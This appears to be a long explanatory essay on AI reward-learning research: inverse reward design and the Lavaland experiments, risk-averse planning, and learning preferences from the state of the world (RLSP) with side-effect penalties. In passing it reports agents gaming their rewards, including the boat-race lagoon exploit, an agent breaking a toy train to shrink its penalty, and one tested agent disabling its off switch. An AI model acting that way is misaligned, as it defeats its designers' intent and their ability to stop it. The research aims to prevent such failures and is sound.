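Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at worst-case planning with the inferred rewards "totally failed", he said in the AXRP interview, and it took a long time to find out why. It failed because the evidence can't determine a constant added to the value of every training path, as Proposition 1 describes. The sampling procedure lets this constant drift at random, so each sampled candidate has a different, arbitrary constant.

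The value of the target is a constant of this kind, because every route in Alice's training environment ended there. Suppose that A and C happen to give the target 0, while the sampled version of B gives it +20. The two routes now have these values:

| Route | Under A | Under B, target +20 | Under C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (3 dirt, 1 lava) | 7 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| Long (6 dirt) | −6 | 14 | −6 | −6 |

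The worst-case planner now crosses the lava. B still gives lava −10, but the target bonus raises B's values for both routes so much that B no longer gives the lowest value for either. An averaging planner would make the same choice as before, since the bonus raises the average of both routes equally. Filan made this point in the interview, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that it might be right. The problem arises when a planner compares one candidate's value for one route with a different candidate's value for another.

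The remedy is to subtract from each candidate's values a number cᵢ, which is the value that candidate gives to some agreed point of comparison. The agent then looks for

max over ξ of [ min over i of (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ) ]

This makes the candidates comparable, but someone has to choose the point of comparison, and that choice can determine what the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions, a₁ and a₂, whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. Suppose we subtract φ₂ from both. Action a₂ is then worth 0 under every candidate, and a₁ is worth w · (φ₁ − φ₂), which is negative for any candidate that prefers a₂. One such candidate makes the worst case of a₁ negative, so the agent takes a₂ unless every candidate prefers a₁. This is a poor basis for a decision, because which features equal zero usually depends on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

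Rob's two routes show how bad this can be, because changing the reference changes his choice even though his posterior and cautious rule stay the same. If the long route is the reference, the short route is worth 13 under A, −7 under B and 3 under C. Its worst case is −7, so Rob takes the long route. If the short route is the reference, the long route is worth −13 under A, 7 under B and −3 under C. Its worst case is −13, so Rob takes the short route and crosses the lava.

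#### Three reference points

One option is to use the initial state, with the designer setting the starting cell's features to zero so that every candidate reward gives staying there the same value. Rob then sets off only if some path beats standing still under every candidate in the sample. When its estimates vary widely, it stays put or tries to, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider desirable.

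Another reference point is the feature counts from training. Here cᵢ is wᵢ · φ̃, the value under candidate i of the behaviour the proxy produced in the training environment. In Alice's case, that behaviour was crossing six cells of dirt to reach the target, which is worth −6 under A and C, and 14 under the version of B with the bonus. After the subtraction, the long route is worth 0 under all three candidates, and the short route is worth 13, −7 and 3. The subtraction cancels the bonus, so Rob goes round the lava. An agent with this reference point falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training.

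The last option compares a path with all the other paths available:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ

After subtracting this, the value of a path is the logarithm of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational walker with weights wᵢ would take it. The agent looks for a path that isn't very improbable under any candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely describe the subtraction as controlling for the total reward available in the world.

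With this last reference point, Rob would cross the lava. If the two routes are the only ones, the short route's lowest log probability is about −7, under B, and the long route's is about −13, under A. Going round the lava gives up 13 points under A, and with this reference point a missed gain counts the same as a loss. Whether the agent is cautious therefore depends on how large a gain it might miss.

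Hadfield-Menell drew a general lesson from this in the AXRP interview. A designer who wants an agent to do something different when it doesn't know what to do has to specify that behavior, because the agent can't work it out from its own uncertainty. In the mathematics, the designer specifies it through the reference point.

#### Which combination did best

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared all six combinations of the two worst-case rules and the three reference points. The choice of rule made the biggest difference, and the step-by-step rule did better. Among the reference points, the training feature counts did best. The researchers think this is because their training and test worlds were so alike. The test maps contained a new terrain, but the agent could usually find a path similar to those in training. They expect the best reference point to vary with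 the situation. If lava surrounded the target, for example, no path to it would resemble anything from training.

They chose the planner by running this comparison on only two of the four kinds of task later used in the main experiment, the ones with simple terrain indicators. The results on those two may therefore look somewhat better than they would have with a planner chosen in advance.

### Four versions of Lavaland

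Lavaland is a gridworld with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. A program generated the maps at random, favouring layouts where neighbouring cells match, so terrain tended to form patches. It also penalised departures from a fixed mix of terrains. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass, which kept the ratio of dirt to grass the same and made the added lava the only systematic change.

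Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal agent, which planned directly with the proxy, with agents that used inverse reward design and cautious planning. They tested both ways of approximating the normalising constant, sampling other proxies and pretending to have seen demonstrations. For each agent, they recorded the share of test runs in which it touched at least one lava cell.

#### A known feature for lava

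In the simplest version, each cell has four indicators, one for each terrain, including lava. Candidates A and B illustrate this case, since the lava indicator is always zero in training.

#### Two sensors that come apart

The second version models reward hacking. Each cell has six features, three from one sensor and three from another, and each set of three indicates grass, dirt or target. In training, both sensors are always right, so it doesn't matter which one the reward relies on. In the test world, one sensor indicates grass for lava cells and the other indicates target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the boat race, where scoring points coincided with winning until the agent found the lagoon.

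Suppose a proxy reward gives +10 for a target and −3 for grass, using the sensor that registers lava as a target. A literal agent values each lava cell at +10 and will go to one if it is closer than the real target. An agent that reasons about the training environment infers that the same weights on the other sensor would have produced the same behaviour there. That second reward function values each lava cell at −3. Both functions value the real target at +10, so a worst-case planner goes there. An averaging planner would value each lava cell at +3.5 and might still stop at one on the way.

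In this version, each sensor indicates a terrain the agent encountered in training, but the combination of readings is new. The agent can use that combination because it kept track of several explanations for the same proxy.

#### Hidden terrain with raw observations

The first two versions give the agent convenient indicators, and the first includes one for a terrain that the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that unrealistic. In the other two versions, the agent sees only a list of 50 numbers for each cell, none of which stands for lava. The numbers are drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain type.

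The designer wants to give +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. To turn these values into a reward on the raw numbers, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 1,000 sampled examples of the three known terrains. The resulting 50 weights work well on target, dirt and grass, but the value they assign to lava is arbitrary because the regression included no examples of it.

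To see how the agent can be uncertain about a terrain it has no label for, suppose each cell has just two measurements. Dirt, grass and target cells differ on the first and read 0 on the second, while lava reads 1 on the second. The weight on the second measurement can't affect behaviour in training, so the posterior includes candidate rewards where that weight is strongly positive and others where it is strongly negative. These candidates assign conflicting values to a cell that reads 1 on the second measurement, so a worst-case planner avoids it. With 50 measurements the pattern is less tidy, but rewards that would implicitly penalise lava are still about as likely as the one the designer specified.

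#### Hidden terrain with classifier outputs

In the last version, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigns the same three values to the labels. This version is closest to the story about Alice, who also built a perception system and defined her reward in terms of its outputs. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels every lava cell as dirt, grass or target.

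### What the agents did

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their results in bar charts without giving the values in the text. With the known lava feature, the agents that used inverse reward design avoided the lava. With the two sensors, they went less often than the literal agent to the cells that looked deceptively like targets. The researchers say the method reliably avoids both kinds of failure in simple problems with binary terrain indicators.

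The results with raw observations were essentially the same. The agents avoided lava even though the designer had forgotten to penalise it and the agents had no indicator for it. This is the paper's most impressive result, because a simple rule about the lava indicator couldn't have produced it.

Classifier outputs were much harder for every agent. The literal agent did worse because a single misclassified lava cell was enough to mislead it. A classifier that labelled five lava cells at random would have an 87 percent chance of labelling at least one as a target. Any such cell would be worth +1 to the literal agent, as much as the real target.

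The other agents did worse for a different reason. They looked for a linear reward on the 50 raw numbers, but the designer's proxy acted on labels, and turning raw numbers into labels is non-linear. With raw observations, the proxy is already the kind of linear reward the agent is looking for, so the agent mainly has to work out how uncertain to be about it. With classifier outputs, the agent must first find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour, then work out the uncertainty around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider finding that reward much easier when the proxy is linear in the raw observations.

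The method worked well when the proxy had the same mathematical form as the candidate rewards, but it struggled when the proxy was built on a classifier's output. A designer like Alice, who wants a robot to recognise terrain, would very likely use a classifier.

The charts are hard to read in more detail. Their scale runs up to 40 percent for the two versions with indicators and up to 80 percent for the two with hidden terrain, so a bar of the same height means twice as much contact with lava in the second pair. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked what the error bars stood for. In the published text, the researchers don't explain the error bars, give the number of runs, or say which of the two approximations did better.

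### What the design leaves open

No person wrote the proxies in these experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the proxy uniformly at random in the two versions with indicators, and used the fixed values +1, +0.1 and −0.2 in the two with hidden terrain. A random proxy can test whether an agent treats a weight as uncertain when it made no difference in training. But because it has no connection to what anyone wants, it can't test Assumption 1, that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. One NIPS reviewer wanted to see the method on a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a human. The researchers listed studies with human subjects as future work, along with designers whose errors are systematic.

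"Inverse Reward Design" compares its agents only with one that takes the proxy reward literally. Its agents both infer a posterior and plan cautiously, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Comparing them with an agent that averaged over the same posterior would have shown how much the caution contributed, and a cautious agent that ignored the proxy and planned with its prior alone would have done the same for the inference. In the version with a known lava feature, even an agent that just avoided any terrain absent from training would have had a perfect score wherever there was a way round.

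Other methods for avoiding side effects would also have been useful comparisons. Some penalise an agent for changes it can't undo. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that an agent using such a method would avoid lava if crossing it caused a change it couldn't undo, but not merely because the designer had left lava out of the reward.

The biggest gap is that the share of runs that touched lava doesn't measure whether the agent reached the target, how long it took or how much grass it crossed. An agent that never moved from a safe starting cell would have scored perfectly. This is a particular problem for inverse reward design, because its main advantage over general doubt is supposed to be that the agent still trusts the parts of the reward that Alice tested. A cautious agent that doubted everything could have had the same score as one that doubted only lava. The researchers show example paths that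 reach the target, but these illustrations don't show how often that happened.

### What caution costs

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) measured true reward, which the Lavaland experiments did not. The test world was a 12-by-12 grid with walls and one or more goals. The agent learned about the true reward by asking questions, which a program answered. After each batch, Liampas tested the agent on a large set of maps. One planner knew the true reward, one maximised the average reward over the posterior, and one was cautious. Regret was how much less true reward each of the last two collected than the first.

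While the agent was still unsure about the reward, the cautious planner took very safe routes and received much less reward. Its regret fell abruptly only once the agent was almost certain of the true reward, when the averaging planner also reached optimal performance. Caution did make outcomes more predictable. In a run where each batch of maps introduced new features, the variance of the cautious planner's reward across the posterior was almost half that of the averaging planner while the agent was very uncertain. But Liampas describes no feature that was disastrous in the way lava is, so this test was better suited to showing the drawbacks of caution than its benefits.

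Liampas compared two kinds of caution. One was the step-by-step worst case, with either 10 or 100 samples. The other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward of each cell:

average − λ × variance

with λ at either 1 or 100. The variance penalty with λ = 1 did best on both regret and predictability. In one map, the agents with 100 samples and with λ = 100 both preferred to stay near the start. Liampas calls this blindness to success, meaning that an agent cares so much about certainty that it may ignore its goal and remain in states it considers safe.

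The good result for λ = 1 doesn't carry over to other worlds, because what counts as a mild penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. For Rob, the lava cell has an average value of 0 and a variance of 99, so the short route is worth −3 − 99λ, and Rob goes round the lava for any λ above about 0.03. With λ = 1, the short route is worth −102, so Rob would cross up to 101 cells of dirt to avoid a single cell of lava, compared with 12 under the worst-case rule. Liampas warns that a very large penalty could make an agent choose an action it knows to be harmful over one whose result is uncertain.

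#### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the most obvious objection to their own method. A cautious agent avoids bad things that the designer didn't foresee, such as lava, but it also avoids good ones, such as a giant pot of gold. Rob can't tell the two apart from its posterior. Under A, the unfamiliar cell is worth +10, but Rob walks round it for the same reason it would walk round real lava.

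The two kinds of caution treat possible gains differently. Suppose Rob's candidates all agreed that the strange cell was harmless, with half of them giving it 0 and half +20. A worst-case planner would take the short route, which would score at least −3, compared with −6 for going round. A planner that subtracted the full variance would go round, since it penalises uncertainty about gains as much as uncertainty about losses. But worst-case planning helps here only if the agent can rule out the bad possibilities, and it can't do that from a proxy written for a world without the strange cell.

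The researchers propose that the agent use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer, and they expect such questions to be key to dealing with wrong objectives. In the example, Rob gets −6 if it always takes the long route. If it always takes the short one, it gets −3 on average but risks −13. If someone told it which candidate was right, it would take the short route under A and C and the long one under B, for an average of about +0.5. The answer would therefore raise the average score of a cautious Rob by about 6.5 points, and that of a Rob that maximises the average by about 3.5.

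This reply accepts the objection. Without new information, no planner can use this posterior to collect the gold and avoid the lava, because the evidence about both is the same. The Lavaland agents had nobody to ask, so the experiment tested only what they did on their own. Asking also requires a designer who is available before the robot has to choose and who can recognise the strange cell from what the robot can report. That may be difficult when the robot has only a list of 50 numbers.

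## What the state of the world reveals about preferences

A robot that has nobody to ask about preferences can still look for evidence of them in the room it has entered. Shah and colleagues imagine a householder, also called Alice, who tells her robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that the robot knows its plan will break the vase but has no reason to avoid this, because its reward covers only the door.

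Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. Most likely, she has been going out of her way to avoid it. Similarly, a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that somebody wanted to pick apples, since someone had to put them in the basket.

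How much the state of the world reveals about Alice's preferences depends on the effort needed to produce it. Keeping a vase intact in a walkway takes some care, and few possible rewards would lead Alice to take it, so an intact vase rules out many of them. Vases gather dust without any effort from her, under nearly every reward, so a dusty vase is little evidence of what she wants.

People also reason from traces like these. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers work out what an unseen person was thinking by reconstructing the events that left the evidence. Their computer model's predictions closely matched people's inferences.

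### How this evidence differs from other kinds

Jeon and colleagues distinguish between information people give on purpose and information they leak. A written reward is the first kind, so it can only cover what the designer was thinking about. Rob's designer said nothing about lava and left no other evidence about it. The vase's owner also said nothing about the vase, but her habit of walking around it left evidence in the room.

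A demonstration shows what a person did at each step, whereas the state of a room shows only the result. A robot that watched Alice cross the room would see whether she stepped on the carpet. A robot that arrives later usually can't tell, because the carpet looks the same either way unless walking on it leaves visible wear. Jeon and colleagues describe a pristine carpet beside a paved path to the same place. A robot that sees both can reasonably infer that people have been avoiding the carpet. A single state generally contains less information than a recording of the behaviour that produced it, but a robot can learn from the state without anyone having to record that behaviour.

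Designers can also specify a task by choosing a goal state, such as a laid table shown in a picture, and rewarding the robot for reaching it. The robot's starting state, however, is not a goal that anyone chose. It includes many things Alice never thought about, such as where the dust has settled, so the robot has to work out which parts she cares about.

### The frame problem

The forgotten vase resembles the frame problem in AI research, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to use logic to describe the effects of actions without listing everything that each action leaves unchanged.

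*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. One rule states that painting an object changes its colour, and another that moving an object changes its position. Together they prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour again. A programmer can add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each property that an action doesn't change, but 10 actions and 100 properties would need almost 1,000 of them. Researchers instead looked for ways to formalise a default, the common sense law of inertia, under which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise.

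Amodei and colleagues suggested in a footnote that side effects seem related to the frame problem, and Shah and colleagues make the comparison explicit. A reward usually covers the task but omits what Shah and colleagues call the frame properties, the things that should stay as they are. The original frame problem concerns what an action changes. Alice's robot already knows this, but it needs to find out which changes she would mind.

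A reward function can leave out many things that people care about. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves and gains more by serving quickly. It might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, or keep serving during a power cut.

A robot could be given a general penalty for changing things. Amodei and colleagues suggested that this would help on average because side effects disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. But a general penalty also discourages changes that people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker. Shah and colleagues try to infer which parts of the status quo people have worked to maintain, so that the robot can protect those and change the rest.

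### One vase and two routes

A small calculation shows how much the robot can learn from an intact vase. Suppose Alice could have reached the door in 3 steps by walking through the vase or 5 by going round it, and each step gives her a reward of −1. The robot initially considers two possibilities equally likely. Either she doesn't mind breaking the vase, or breaking it gives her a reward of −4. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

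| Alice's attitude | Through the vase | Round the vase | Probability that the vase is intact | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | −3 | −5 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Breakage costs her 4 | −7 | −5 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

If she doesn't mind, the probability that she goes round is

exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + exp(−3)] = 0.119

If she does mind, it is

exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + exp(−7)] = 0.881

The robot's belief that she cares about the vase therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The robot could also consider a third possibility, that she would gain 4 from breaking the vase. If that were so, the probability of the vase being intact would be only about 0.002, so the intact vase practically rules this possibility out.

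If Alice crosses the room twice and chooses her route separately each time, the posterior probability that she cares rises to 0.982. The longer people have used a room, the more the robot can learn from what is still intact.

Suppose the vase stands in a far corner, where no sensible route would pass it. It would stay intact whether or not Alice cared about it. The likelihood of finding it intact is about 1 under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at 0.5. The robot has learned nothing about whether Alice cares about this vase, just as Rob learned nothing about lava from a reward written for a world without any.

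### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), extends the two-route calculation to real rooms, which could have reached their present state in many ways, and to rewards with many weights.

RLSP assumes that one person with fixed preferences acted for T steps and that the robot then observed the final state, s₀. The robot knows the possible actions, the transitions and the features. It also knows the person's starting state, or a probability for each possible one.

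The person chooses each action with the Boltzmann formula:

πₜ(a | s, w) = exp(Qₜ(s, a)) / Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a′))

Here Qₜ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at time t. It adds the reward for the current state to the expected value of the state that follows:

Qₜ(s, a) = w · φ(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

The value V of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions. If no move involves chance, choosing actions with these values is equivalent to choosing a whole path with the Boltzmann formula, as in the two-route example. But RLSP attaches rewards to states, so a broken vase reduces Alice's reward at every remaining step, while in the example it reduces her reward only once.

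The probability of a particular past ξ is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the action she took and of the state it led to. The robot can't see which past occurred, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state:

p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(ξ | w)

This is the likelihood of the weights w. In the two-route example, the sum has a single term because only one path leaves the vase intact. Adding another path around the vase, 6 steps long, would raise the probability of an intact vase to 0.156 if Alice didn't mind breakage and to 0.910 if she did. The posterior probability that she cares would fall from 0.881 to 0.853. With more harmless ways to cross the room, an intact vase is less surprising and so slightly weaker evidence that she cares.

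Jeon and colleagues had to change this likelihood to fit it into their general formula. They treat Alice as if she chose the final state directly, and value each state by the average reward of the paths that lead to it. This can produce a different posterior from RLSP's. With the extra 6-step path, the average reward for leaving the vase intact falls to −5.5, and the posterior probability that Alice cares rises to 0.915. In their version, the inferior path makes an intact vase less rewarding for her, whereas in RLSP it is one more way for the vase to survive.

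#### Adjusting the weights

RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the logarithm of the likelihood fastest. That direction is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(ξ | s₀, w) ∇ ln p(ξ | w)

Each possible past contributes the gradient that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would compute if the robot had watched it happen. RLSP weights each gradient by the probability of that past, given the observed state and the current guess at the reward.

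When no move involves chance, the gradient for one past is a simple difference:

∇ ln p(ξ | w) = φ(ξ) − E[φ]

The first term is the feature counts of that past. The second is the feature counts that a person with the current weights would produce on average from the same start. RLSP raises a feature's weight if the feature is more common in the possible pasts than the current weights predict, and lowers it if the feature is less common. When the outcomes of actions are partly random, a further correction accounts for Alice having chosen her action without knowing how it would turn out.

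In the two-route example, suppose the robot first guesses a weight of 0 for breakage. A person with that weight would break 0.881 vases on average, but in the only past consistent with the evidence, the person broke none. The gradient is 0 − 0.881 = −0.881, so RLSP lowers the weight. At a weight of −4, the expected number of broken vases is 0.119 and the gradient is −0.119, which is still negative but closer to zero.

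### Why dynamic programming is enough in a small grid

Someone who can move in four directions for 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves. RLSP can account for all of them without listing them by using dynamic programming, which reuses partial results. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so all the pasts that reach the same state at the same time can share the rest of the calculation.

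The algorithm first works backwards from the final step. For each state and time, it computes the state's value to Alice and the feature counts she would expect to produce from there. It then works forwards from the start, computing the probability that she is in each state and keeping a running total of the gradient for that state. At the end, it divides the total for the observed state by the probability of that state, which gives the exact gradient.

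A grid of twelve cells and one vase has 24 states, since the vase can be intact or broken wherever Alice is. With four actions and 20 steps, each pass considers 1,920 combinations of state, action and time. Each additional breakable object doubles the number of states, so the same grid with 20 vases would have more than 12 million. Larger environments therefore need approximations, such as those in a later version for simulated robots.

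### A best estimate instead of a posterior

The posterior of 0.881 in the example comes from comparing two possible attitudes, but RLSP itself returns a single best estimate of the weights. Shah and colleagues combine the likelihood with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which favours small weights, and find the most probable weights given both.

In this example, the intact vase shows that breakage is probably bad, but the prior largely determines how bad the robot takes it to be. Without a prior, the weight on breakage would fall without limit, because a harsher penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. With a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation is 2, the best estimate of the weight is −2. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about −0.77. If each extra step carries a penalty of 1, the robot would make a one-step detour to save the vase in the first case but not in the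 second.

A single estimate also does not distinguish knowing that Alice is indifferent from knowing nothing about her preference. For the vase in the far corner, the evidence gives a gradient of about zero, so the estimate stays at zero, the centre of the prior. A robot that plans with this estimate treats the vase as worthless, even though the two-way calculation leaves it uncertain whether Alice cares about that vase.

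Shah and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that samples from the full posterior. In their first experiments, they averaged the samples, found the method slower and noisier than RLSP, and did not test it further. They suggest that later work could use the full posterior for risk-averse planning, or to find uncertain features and ask Alice about them.

### Oxygen in the air

Shah and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there. RLSP would not infer this preference, because the air would contain the same oxygen whether or not the person in its model valued it. The likelihood of the observed state is therefore the same for every weight on oxygen, as it was for the vase in the far corner.

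The idea that the world already suits people combines two claims, that its present state is good for them and that they made it so. RLSP relies on the second, while a general penalty for changing things needs only the first. That penalty would give a robot a reason to leave the oxygen alone, but would also discourage it from making coffee.

Shah and colleagues write that the atmosphere meets the human preference for breathable air in spite of human action, which suggests that RLSP could also infer the wrong preference. A robot that saw people burning fuel and changing the air might conclude that they wanted the change, or at least did not mind it, when they were only trying to keep warm. The researchers think the problem matters little for household robots but may be important for more capable systems. They offer no fix for it within RLSP.

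### A messy room

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite case, in which a person cares about something but hasn't acted on it. In its example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, and the mess makes it hard to infer how clean he would like it to be.

The size of the robot's error depends on what it knows about Bob's time. Suppose it initially thinks that a clean room is equally likely to be worth 3 to him or nothing. If the robot knows that he is busy and that cleaning would cost him 5, it expects a mess with probability 0.881 if he values a clean room and 0.993 if he doesn't. Seeing a mess therefore lowers its probability that he values a clean room only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.47. If it wrongly thinks that cleaning would cost him 1, it expects a mess with probability 0.119 if he values a clean room and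 0.731 if he doesn't. Seeing a mess then lowers its probability to 0.14, because it mistakes his lack of time for a lack of interest.

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but treats them as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that people depart from the best choice more systematically, for instance because of false beliefs or strong temptations, and that treating these departures as unstructured errors risks inferring the wrong preferences. When people and the paper's model were given the same simple choices to infer preferences from, both explained the choices by such systematic causes. Bob's mess is also systematic, since he will leave the room untidy every day that he is busy.

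It is similarly difficult to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to get what they want, such as a new tenant who hasn't yet found the best place for the furniture. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a learner over time. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. RLSP has less evidence because it uses only one state, which doesn't show whether the person's choices were improving.

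Lindner and colleagues accept that the state of a room can't fully replace other information about what people want, but expect it to reduce how much of that information people have to provide. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah proposes that the robot use the state to form a prior belief and update it as it interacts with the person. Bob's mess would make the robot doubt that he wants a clean room, and a request to tidy up would correct that belief.

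### Known transitions and hand-coded features

Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its world works and that people have supplied the right features. They call both assumptions unrealistic but argue that they are necessary when the robot sees only one state.

The robot needs to know the environment's transitions to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. If it didn't know that vases gather dust on their own, it might conclude that she wanted them dusty. RLSP also assumes that Alice had finished acting when the robot arrived, so a robot that arrived the day before she moved house could infer that she liked having boxes in her living room. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), which presents another method for inferring goals from a single snapshot, describes this assumption as observing the state at the end of a fixed number of steps.

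The features limit which preferences the robot can infer. Without this limit, a reward of 1 for the exact state observed and 0 for any other would explain the evidence very well. Lindner and colleagues warn that learning the features and the reward together from one state would probably produce a degenerate reward of this kind, which would lead the robot to try to keep everything exactly as it was.

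The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related objection to the common sense law of inertia, which holds that most actions leave most things unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined any particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was switched on. Flicking the switch then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so whether the law holds depends on which properties we count. Amodei and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with penalties for change, since a spinning fan may count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes it.

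In the vase example, the researchers give the robot a feature that counts broken vases. Alice can forget to penalise breakage, but whoever designs the features has to remember that vases can break. RLSP finds the sign and size of a weight on a property that somebody has already chosen to measure. The known lava indicator in the simplest version of Lavaland gave its agent similar help.

Shah and colleagues are optimistic that later work can relax both assumptions, perhaps by adapting existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning. They consider unknown transitions particularly challenging because a robot cannot learn how a world works from a single state. It would have to build a model while acting and revise the inferred preferences as the model improved. It could therefore break the vase before it had learned enough to infer that Alice had been avoiding it.

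## Five tests of learning from the initial state

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small gridworlds, where the robot knew the transitions and had features for everything that mattered. Each world has a true reward, a starting state for Alice, and a later state in which the robot starts. The robot receives a proxy reward, which they call the specified reward. In all but one test, this reward omits part of the true reward.

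The robot needs the proxy to give it something to do. RLSP assumes that Alice was acting on her preferences, so the reward it infers will probably be highest in the state she left behind. A robot following only this reward would often stand still, which would show little about the method. The researchers therefore had the robot plan with a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the proxy. They examined the weights RLSP inferred and measured the robot's expected true reward as a fraction of an optimal policy's.

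### Three agents for comparison

The literal agent plans with the proxy alone. Its behaviour shows what goes wrong in each world if nothing corrects the omission.

The deviation penalty discourages the robot from changing any feature of the state it found, s₀. The robot's reward in state s is

w̃ · φ(s) − λ‖φ(s) − φ(s₀)‖

where w̃ is the proxy's weights, λ sets the size of the penalty, and the last term measures how far the features have moved. The penalty is the same whether the robot caused the change or not, and whether or not anyone wanted it.

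Relative reachability penalises the robot for closing off possibilities. It comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper on side effects. At each step the robot loses λ times

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The sum runs over all |S| states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. Shah and colleagues used a version of R that ignores distance. If no move involves chance, this R is 1 when the robot can reach x from s and 0 when it can't.

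Suppose a robot can stand in any of 12 cells and can knock a vase off a shelf. There are 24 states, 12 with the vase intact and 12 with it broken. A robot that does nothing can reach all 24, but one that has broken the vase can reach only 12, so the penalty is λ × 0.5. With two vases there are 48 states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable, so the penalty rises from λ × 0.5 to λ × 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can return to the state it would be in if it had done nothing, would be λ for one broken vase or for both.

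The world changes even without the agent, so Krakovna and colleagues compare it with what would have happened anyway. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When relative reachability uses the starting state as its reference, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because no state containing the dish can be reached once the customer has eaten it. When the reference is the agent's inaction, the agent leaves the sushi alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives the same reason for avoiding the starting state as a reference, and compares each action with doing nothing for a single step.

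The version that Shah and colleagues chose was among the best performers across the three main worlds in Krakovna and colleagues' own tests, though in a fourth world it led the agent to disable its off switch. But neither relative reachability nor the deviation penalty accounts for what anyone wants. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. They rely on the reward for the omelette being large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few steps saved by walking through a vase are not worth the penalty for breaking it.

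### What happened in each world

The batteries world has an easy and a hard version, so the five worlds give six results.

| Method | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Deviation penalty | Pass | Fail | Fail | Only with a small penalty | Fail | Pass |
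| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Only with a small penalty | Fail | Pass |
| RLSP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

#### A vase in the way

This is the room from the original example, with a vase on the shortest path to the purple door. Lindner and colleagues, who later used the same worlds, report that the proxy reward is 1 for each step the robot spends at the door, and that the true reward also subtracts 1 for each step the vase is broken. A robot that breaks the vase therefore gets a true reward of zero for each step at the door.

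The literal agent breaks the vase by walking through it. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases because Alice left this one intact, so its robot goes around it. Both penalties also protect the vase, one because breaking it would change a feature and the other because doing so would make every state with an intact vase unreachable.

#### A toy train

A toy train runs round a track in the same kind of room and breaks if the robot steps on it. The features now include the train's location and whether it is broken. The true reward penalises broken trains as well as broken vases, and the proxy again covers only the door. This tests whether a method can distinguish the robot's effects from changes that happen by themselves.

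The deviation penalty fails badly because its robot immediately breaks the train to keep it where it was. This reduces the penalty, since a moving train changes two location features, one for the cell it left and one for the cell it entered, while a train broken on the spot changes only the breakage feature.

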